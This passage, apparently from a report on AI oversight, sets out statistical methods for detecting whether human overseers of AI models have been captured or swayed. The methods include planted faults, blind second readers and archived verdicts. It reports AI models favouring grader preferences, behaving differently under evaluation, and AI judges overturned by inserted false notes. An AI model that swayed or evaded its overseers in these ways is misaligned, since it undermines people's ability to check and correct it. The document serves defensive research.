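| Criterion (c) | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

In the middle column, she can tell faulty work from sound work as well as before, but she objects less. In the last column, she objects as readily as she did in January, but she confuses the two kinds of work more often. An auditor who planted only faults could not distinguish these cases, because the share she caught would fall from 80% to 60% in both. The hit rate that airports record has the same weakness, since a screener who flagged every bag would score 100%.

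Overall accuracy can be even more misleading. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 real items are faulty. At her January rates, the overseer misses 10 faults and wrongly flags 95 sound items, making 105 mistakes. If she objects less in June, she misses 20 faults and wrongly flags about 29 sound items. She then makes about 49 mistakes, less than half as many as before, even though she misses twice as many faults. The change is for the worse only if missing a fault does more than about seven times as much harm as wrongly flagging a sound item. Missing a dangerous dosage clearly does, but missing a clumsy sentence probably doesn't.

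These formulas assume that her impressions of faulty items vary as much as her impressions of sound ones. If they don't, a change in criterion alone can look like a change in discriminability. Confidence ratings let an auditor check the assumption, because they show how her hit and false-alarm rates would change if she flagged more or fewer items.

### How many cases to plant

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in faults flagged, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 80 planted faults in each period:

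number of faults = 7.85 × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² = 79

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. By the same formula, detecting the fall in false alarms from 10% to 3% takes about 190 sound items in each period.

With 80 faults and 200 sound items in each period, the 95% interval for the rise in criterion would be about 0.3 to 0.9, which is clear evidence of a change. The interval for the change in discriminability (d′) would be −0.6 to 0.6. The auditor could say that the overseer objects less, but couldn't rule out a substantial loss of skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) calculates that even 100 faulty and 100 sound items measure d′ only to within about 0.5.

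Collecting this many cases takes time. Pistillo and colleagues report that human staff at Anthropic review about 50 records of AI activity a week. If 5% of these were planted, as in Houston, there would be two or three planted cases a week. Planting 80 faults would take 32 weeks, and adding 200 sound items would bring the total to more than two years. The auditor could save time by taking sound items from ordinary work, if somebody verified them afterwards. Combining results from several overseers would also save time, but would show only whether the group had changed.

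### When faults are rare

People miss more faults when faults are rare, even if nobody has influenced them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured it by adding 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in a test session, where half the cases had cancer. The last two rows below follow from the published error rates.

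| | Ordinary work (about 1% with cancer) | Test session (50% with cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

Every one of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work was found by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six. Most of the evidence points to a change in criterion. With so few cases, the difference in d′ could easily be due to chance, and the radiologists also knew that the second session was a test.

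Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, found a clearer change in criterion when they had more than 200 people compare fingerprints. Participants wrongly called 45% of the pairs from different people matches when such pairs made up half the total, and 70% when they made up a tenth. Their ability to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones didn't detectably change, and forensic science trainees were as susceptible as novices. Earlier attempts to prevent the effect with warnings or slower responses had largely failed. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment that didn't find the effect, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

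Capture is hard to detect because an overseer may also start to object less when the model improves and she sees fewer faults. Her criterion could rise from 0.2 to 0.8 without any influence from the model's arguments or manner.

A control group can separate the effect of rarer faults from the effect of the model. Its members would review work in which faults have become rarer by the same amount, but would have no contact with the model. If their detection of planted faults fell from 80% to 70% while the overseer's group fell from 80% to 60%, rarity would explain about 10 of the 20 points, and the model might explain the rest. Detecting that difference would take about 600 planted faults per group in each period, because it is calculated from four uncertain rates.

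Planting faults also makes them more common. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) added known targets to a simplified search task, raising the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. People flagged more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) stayed about the same. An auditor should therefore plant few faults and keep the rate constant, since a sudden increase could hide a drift toward leniency.

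Feedback can also distort the measurement. Telling an overseer each time she misses a planted fault may help her correct herself, as airports intend, but the auditor would then be measuring her judgment with that help. Telling her only at the end of the period would give a better measure of how she judges ordinary work.

### Capture, fatigue or lost skill

A control group can show that contact with the model made a difference, but the cause could still be lost skill or fatigue. The most useful comparison is between faults that match the model's tendency and faults that don't. Suppose the model tends to play down side effects. An auditor can change a side effect's correct frequency of "1 in 100" to "1 in 1,000" in one leaflet and "1 in 10" in another. Both are tenfold errors in the same sentence, but only the first plays down the side effect.

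The reviewer may find one kind of fault easier to detect from the start, so the auditor should compare how much each detection rate changes over time. If she flags 80% of both kinds in January, then 55% of the understatements and 78% of the overstatements in June, general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. If both rates fall to 65%, the results don't suggest that she has moved toward the model's position. Detecting a 20-point fall that affects only one kind takes about 140 faults of each kind in each period.

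Other comparisons help to identify fatigue and lost skill. The next table shows the pattern that each cause would most likely produce.

| | Faults missed more often | Sound items flagged | After several days' rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Mainly those that favour the model | Fewer | Little change |
| Fatigue | Both kinds | More or fewer | Improves |
| Lost skill | Both kinds | More | Little change |

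Gan and Gan suggest testing for lost skill by measuring people with and without their usual automated help. If an overseer's unaided d′ has fallen since an earlier unaided test, the drop can't come from deferring to the tool during the test. They cite a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have made less effort or seen different patients. Planted cases would rule out the last explanation, because the auditor would know how many faults there were to find.

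The same tests can reveal deference. If the overseer and the tool rely on independent evidence and she combines it well, their squared d′ values should add up. Suppose she has a d′ of 1.5 alone and the tool has 2.0:

expected d′ together = √(1.5² + 2.0²) = 2.5

If she reaches only 2.0 with the tool's help, she could have done as well by copying it. Gan and Gan point out that the shortfall could also mean she and the tool detect the same faults, in which case she adds little as a check even if she never defers to it.

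None of these patterns is conclusive. An overseer who has come to trust the model completely may stop checking anything closely and miss both kinds of fault, as a tired person would. Capture can also look like lost skill. If months of reading the model's comments have drawn an overseer's attention to readability, she may stop checking for side effects. Her d′ for side-effect faults will then fall, even though she could still find them if asked to look.

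A change in how often the overseer catches one kind of fault may also have an innocent explanation. If the developer has trained the model to stop understating side effects, that fault will be rarer in the overseer's real work, and the low-prevalence effect could make her miss it more often when it does appear. To check for this, the auditor would need to know how often each kind of fault occurs in that work.

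### Where nobody knows the right answer

To plant a case, the auditor must be able to establish the answer without relying on the overseer. This is easy for a dosage but often impossible for the work that scalable oversight is meant to cover. The auditor doesn't always have to be able to solve the problem, though. For example, an auditor who couldn't have written a computer-checked proof can still alter a step, confirm that the altered proof fails the check, and see whether an overseer finds the mistake.

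No similar check exists for whether a model is safe enough to release. An auditor can plant a false claim in the safety report, such as a test that nobody ran, but can't check the overseer's judgment of acceptable risk against a verified answer. An overseer could find every false claim and still have adopted the model's view of how much risk to accept. Gan and Gan make the general point that planted faults only measure detection of the kinds of fault planted.

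## Can independent second readers reveal a captured overseer?

Planted cases need a known answer, and the work that most needs oversight often has none. For such work, an auditor can use a blind second reading, in which another person judges the same case without seeing the model's view or the overseer's verdict. Two careful people will disagree on some cases by chance, but if the overseer sides with the model in most of those disagreements, chance is an unlikely explanation. The auditor can check this without knowing who was right.

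### Counting which way the disagreements lean

Suppose a computer picks 400 of an overseer's past cases at random. An auditor removes the model's notes and the overseer's verdicts, then gives the cases to readers with similar training who have never worked with the model. The model always presents its work as good, so approving the work counts as agreeing with the model.

The overseer and the readers disagree on 60 cases. In 42 of these she approved the work and the reader rejected it, and in the other 18 it was the other way round. If she were no more lenient than the readers, the split would be about 30 to 30. The standard test divides the difference by the square root of the number of disagreements:

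z = (42 − 18) / √60 = 3.1

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 500 audits. Her approval rate is 6 percentage points (24/400) higher than the readers', with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points.

The 340 agreements don't help show whether disagreements lean in one direction, so the number of second readings an audit needs depends on how often the overseer and the readers disagree. An 80% chance of detecting a 65–35 split requires about 85 disagreements. If they disagree on 15% of cases, the audit needs about 570 second readings.

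The total number of disagreements is a poor measure of influence, since even fingerprint examiners changed about a tenth of their own verdicts when nobody had tried to sway them. One unusually strict reader could also make any overseer look lenient, so the auditor should divide the cases among several readers.

### When a lean is innocent

An overseer's consistent lean toward the model doesn't prove capture, or even influence. A good model is usually right, so an overseer who is better at the job than the second readers will side with it more often than they do.

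Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which the model answers 900 correctly. The second readers are right 80% of the time. One overseer ignores the model completely and is right 90% of the time because she has more experience. Another would be right 80% of the time alone, but he adopts the model's answer on a random half of the questions. If their errors are otherwise unrelated, the audit would produce these results on average:

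| | Experienced overseer, not influenced | Overseer who defers half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the overseer sided with the model | 170 | 210 |
| Disagreements in which the reader sided with the model | 90 | 80 |
| Share in the model's favour | 65% | 72% |
| Overseer sided with the model and it was wrong | 8 | 48 |

Both overseers lean clearly toward the model, and the difference between 65% and 72% is too small to tell them apart in an audit of ordinary size. The last row distinguishes them easily, and to fill it in, the auditor only has to establish the right answer for the disagreements in which the overseer sided with the model, about a fifth of the cases.

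Where nobody can establish the right answer, the auditor can repeat the audit every few months with new readers. If an overseer's share rises from 50% to 70%, she has changed relative to people who are like she used to be. A constant difference in strictness between her and the readers couldn't explain the rise. But she may have learned something true from the model, so the auditor would still need to look at her reasons.

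### Back-checks on pollution auditors

The best evidence that independent rechecking can expose biased judges comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

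About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also arranged back-checks, in which independent technicians repeated a random share of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy.

Under the usual system, the auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), while independent measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Careless measurement would have produced errors in both directions, so this pattern suggested favouritism. Auditors working under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

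The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the back-checks would have achieved without random assignment and central pay. It also studied a different problem from capture by an AI system. Some auditors worked under the old and new arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that they knew how to get the right answer and had been paid not to. Better incentives would do much less to correct an overseer who sincerely believes her verdicts are her own. But comparing measurements would work just as well on her, because it doesn't depend on the cause of her bias.

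### Rotating supervisors

Bank supervision is close to a natural experiment with second readers. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many American banks, on a schedule the banks don't control. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi compared the two groups' ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

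That difference alone couldn't show whether the state supervisors were too soft or the federal ones too harsh. But greater leniency by state supervisors went with higher rates of bank failure, which suggests that the state supervisors were too soft. The researchers found no sign that they were lenient in the hope of jobs at the banks. They seem to have been lenient partly because they gave more weight to the local economy. A supervisor's standard can therefore shift toward the institutions she supervises without any corrupt motive, so this case resembles AI oversight more closely than the Gujarat case does.

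Rotation may also affect people before they leave. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied Chinese companies whose lead auditors had to be replaced after a fixed term. Auditors required more corrections to the accounts in the departing lead auditor's last year and in the successor's first. The successor had a fresh view, and the departing lead auditor probably knew that someone would soon go through the files. An overseer who expects a second reading might also become more careful.

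The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants full time and has long limited how many years each may stay at one site, usually to seven. The limit is meant to protect the inspectors' objectivity, but it is a rule of thumb and isn't evidence of how quickly objectivity fades. Familiarity with an AI system could build up much faster, since an overseer can read thousands of a model's answers in a month.

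Rotating overseers also loses knowledge. Just as a new inspector doesn't know which pump has failed before, a new overseer doesn't know which kinds of error the model tends to hide. Moving overseers between teams that all use the same model would lose this knowledge without bringing in anyone independent.

### When the material itself persuades

In Gujarat, the technicians who did the back-checks measured the smoke themselves, so persuasive writing couldn't affect their readings. A second reader of an AI system's work often has to read text that the system wrote. If that text is misleadingly confident, it may sway her as much as it swayed the overseer. If it does, the two will agree, and the audit won't detect that the overseer was influenced.

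A blind second reading therefore detects only the influence of things that the overseer was exposed to and the second reader wasn't, such as the model's notes or months of earlier work with the model.

Training can shape a model's output to suit whoever grades it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed models increasingly favouring what graders prefer over what users ask for as reinforcement learning went on. The same work found that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. A transcript may therefore already suit the preferences of both the overseer and the second reader.

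An auditor can partly solve this by giving the second reader different material about the same case. For a coding task, the second reader could get the code and test results without the model's explanation. For a research plan, the second reader could get a version that another person has restated in plain words. If the overseer's judgments lean in one direction compared with the second reader's, but only when the second reader works from the plainer version, that would suggest that the model's wording influences people. It could also mean that the plainer version left out something important, so the auditor would need to check a few of those cases by hand.

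### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October and November 2026, two AI companies announced that outside assessors would work on their premises. These assessors are second readers, because they examine evidence that company staff have already judged. They will also spend weeks or months in close contact with the models.

Anthropic said on 15 October that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can, however, require some redactions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it could disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly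 on the redacted material.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit, details its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
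|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Access | Like an employee's | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require some redactions | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Two reports, and OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |

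Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce can ask for more access during its stay and will report what access OpenAI refused.

Most criticism has been about access and personal ties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's, but Transluce says it doesn't have this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial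 auditors would probably disqualify METR.

The Gujarat reforms are a useful standard for judging these arrangements. They stopped plants from choosing their own auditors, whereas the AI companies chose their assessors, and OpenAI must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce accepts only computing costs and facilities from OpenAI. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund such work and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

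The assessors' terms include safeguards for independence. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest, and its protocols for all four assessors cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Like Anthropic's independence requirements, these safeguards address pressure from the company, and none of them tests whether a model has influenced the assessors.

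The short stays at OpenAI limit exposure, much as a term limit would. But Transluce plans a follow-up in early 2027 with a more complete assessment and deeper access, and it doesn't say that it will send different people. METR has staff at Anthropic and will also assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so some of its people could spend most of the year working with models from one company or the other.

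Testing the assessors would not be hard. Transluce will have access to many transcripts from OpenAI's training and evaluation runs, and METR will see transcripts from the run it is assessing. Each organisation could set aside 200 transcripts before its staff arrive. Both the embedded staff and colleagues who have no contact with OpenAI's models could judge half of the set at the start and the other half at the end. If the embedded staff grew more lenient over those weeks and their colleagues didn't, that would be a reason to look closely at the report. With 200 transcripts, the test would detect only a large change.

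Confidentiality is the main obstacle to using independent second readers. Outside colleagues may not be allowed to see the transcripts, and the public can't see redacted evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. Publishing more of the evidence would also create second readers without burdening the assessors, because anyone qualified could reach their own verdict before reading the official one.

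### AI models as second readers

Human second readers are expensive, so an auditor may prefer to use another AI model for long transcripts. A new copy of a model has no memory of months spent with the system under review unless someone supplies it, and it can judge thousands of cases in a day. But the material it reads can still sway it.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four AI judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed its task. Each judge assessed a case three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated this with one false sentence added, which said that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion.

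Across five sets of tasks, that sentence overturned up to 40% of a judge's initially correct verdicts. Even a note from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten. In most of the harmful changes by the two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note. Those two judges changed their verdicts more often when they investigated for longer, perhaps partly because hard cases take longer and are easier to overturn.

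The sentence had more effect on the judge when it was a claim that a fault was present than when it was only a request to look for one. It had the most effect when attributed to a domain expert and the least when attributed to an earlier AI judge. An auditor who uses an AI model as a second reader should therefore remove the first verdict and every comment that hints at it. The auditor should also remove such hints from the record under review, because a claim inserted partway through the agent's own work still had about half the effect.

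Detailed accounts of a model's work can also make an AI reader too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* gave five AI overseers 19 recommendation tasks that always included the evidence needed to find any error. The researchers varied the amount of claimed checking in the accompanying account. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors regardless of the account, but the most susceptible one rejected 58% of the correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the most detailed one. In the pooled results, each increase in detail raised the odds of a wrong rejection by about 44%. The effect came mainly from the three open-weight models (those that anyone can download), and the two frontier models hardly changed.

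A second reader that rejects too much good work will make an innocent overseer look captured. If the overseer correctly approved 90 of 100 sound recommendations, the most susceptible AI reader would have approved about 42 when given no account from the model under review and 4 when given a detailed one. In nearly all their disagreements, the overseer would appear to favor the model, and this apparent bias would grow as the model wrote longer accounts. The auditor can guard against this by first measuring how often the AI reader rejects planted cases known to be sound.

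### Shared mistakes

An AI reader can also make the opposite error and approve whatever the first model got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Their method builds on a measure called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

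Agreement here means that both are right or both are wrong, and the expected figure is what two unrelated judges with the same accuracies would reach by luck. Suppose an overseer and an AI reader are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If the observed agreement is 94%, then:

error consistency = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

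In 100 cases, the overseer makes ten mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the reader would be right on nine of those ten. With an error consistency of 0.67, the reader shares seven of her mistakes and is right on only three. The two still look reliable because they agree more often than they would if their errors were unrelated.

Goel and colleagues refined this measure to distinguish between different wrong answers, then compared nine AI judges with the models they were judging. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. This was partly because accurate models tend to resemble one another, but the correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. One judge rated a smaller model from its own family 71% correct and a more accurate model from another developer 67% correct. Auditors therefore have to measure how often the second reader's mistakes coincide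 with those of the model under review, even when the two models come from different companies.

The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They studied models from early 2025 or before, so the degree of similarity may be quite different today. But if the trend has continued, the AI readers best able to follow a frontier model's work are also the most likely to miss the same things it does.

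### When nobody is unexposed

Every human second reading described so far needs a qualified person whom the system hasn't influenced, and such people may soon be hard to find. More than a billion people use AI, and METR had trouble recruiting developers who would work without it, even for pay. A specialist who has never used the model under review has probably used a similar one, and if models share their mistakes, she may have picked up the same ones.

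Worse, the audit would appear to show an improvement. Suppose a captured overseer approves 80% of the work she sees each year. In the first year, second readers who don't use AI approve 65% of the same work, so her measured lean toward the model is 15 points. By the third year, the readers all use similar models and approve 79%. Her measured lean has shrunk to one point, although she hasn't changed.

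Archived verdicts are one way to detect a shift across a whole profession, which a comparison between colleagues can't reveal. An organisation can have people judge a set of cases before they start working with a system, then store the cases with all the evidence, the verdicts and the reasons. Anyone can judge those cases again years later. If readers in 2026 approved 60 of 100 cases and a new group in 2029 approves 75, the standard has moved.

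However, an archive can't show why the standard moved. The field may have learned that some of its old worries were unfounded. Cases whose outcomes are now known would help, just as bank failures helped to show which supervisors had been too lenient. Transcripts from a 2026 model may also look so primitive in 2029 that people judge them by a different standard from the one they use at work. And no archive can contain verdicts on kinds of behaviour that models hadn't yet shown when it was made.

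A saved AI model could serve as a similar fixed point. An organisation that keeps an AI judge's weights and exact instructions can apply the same judge to new work years later, which is impossible with a person. A growing gap between the saved judge's assessments and those of human overseers would at least show an auditor when to investigate, but it might mean only that the judge was out of date, since its mistakes would stay the same too.

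The other reply is a protected panel, a group of experts who agree to avoid the system and others like it for a fixed period. Human staff at Anthropic review about 50 records a week, and at that rate one full-time reader could complete the 570 second readings calculated earlier in under three months. Finding suitable experts is much harder. Those who volunteer to avoid AI may already distrust it, in which case their disagreements with an overseer would be biased against the model from the start. Randomly assigning willing experts to a year with the model or a year without it would solve this, provided those assigned to go without it didn't drop out.

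Panel members may also lose track of what current models can do. Someone who hasn't used one for a year might approve something dangerous because she thinks it is impossible. She would also still encounter AI-written text in papers and news, so a realistic panel would have less exposure to AI, but not zero. The panel could still reveal influence if its members used the model sufficiently less than ordinary overseers, but a smaller difference in exposure produces a smaller difference in verdicts. If the difference in verdicts fell by half, the audit would need about four times as many cases.

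For most organisations, archives are the more practical choice, and protected panels make sense mainly for a few decisions, such as whether to release a frontier model. An organisation can set up a panel later if it finds willing people, but it has to collect overseers' verdicts for the archive before they begin working with the model.
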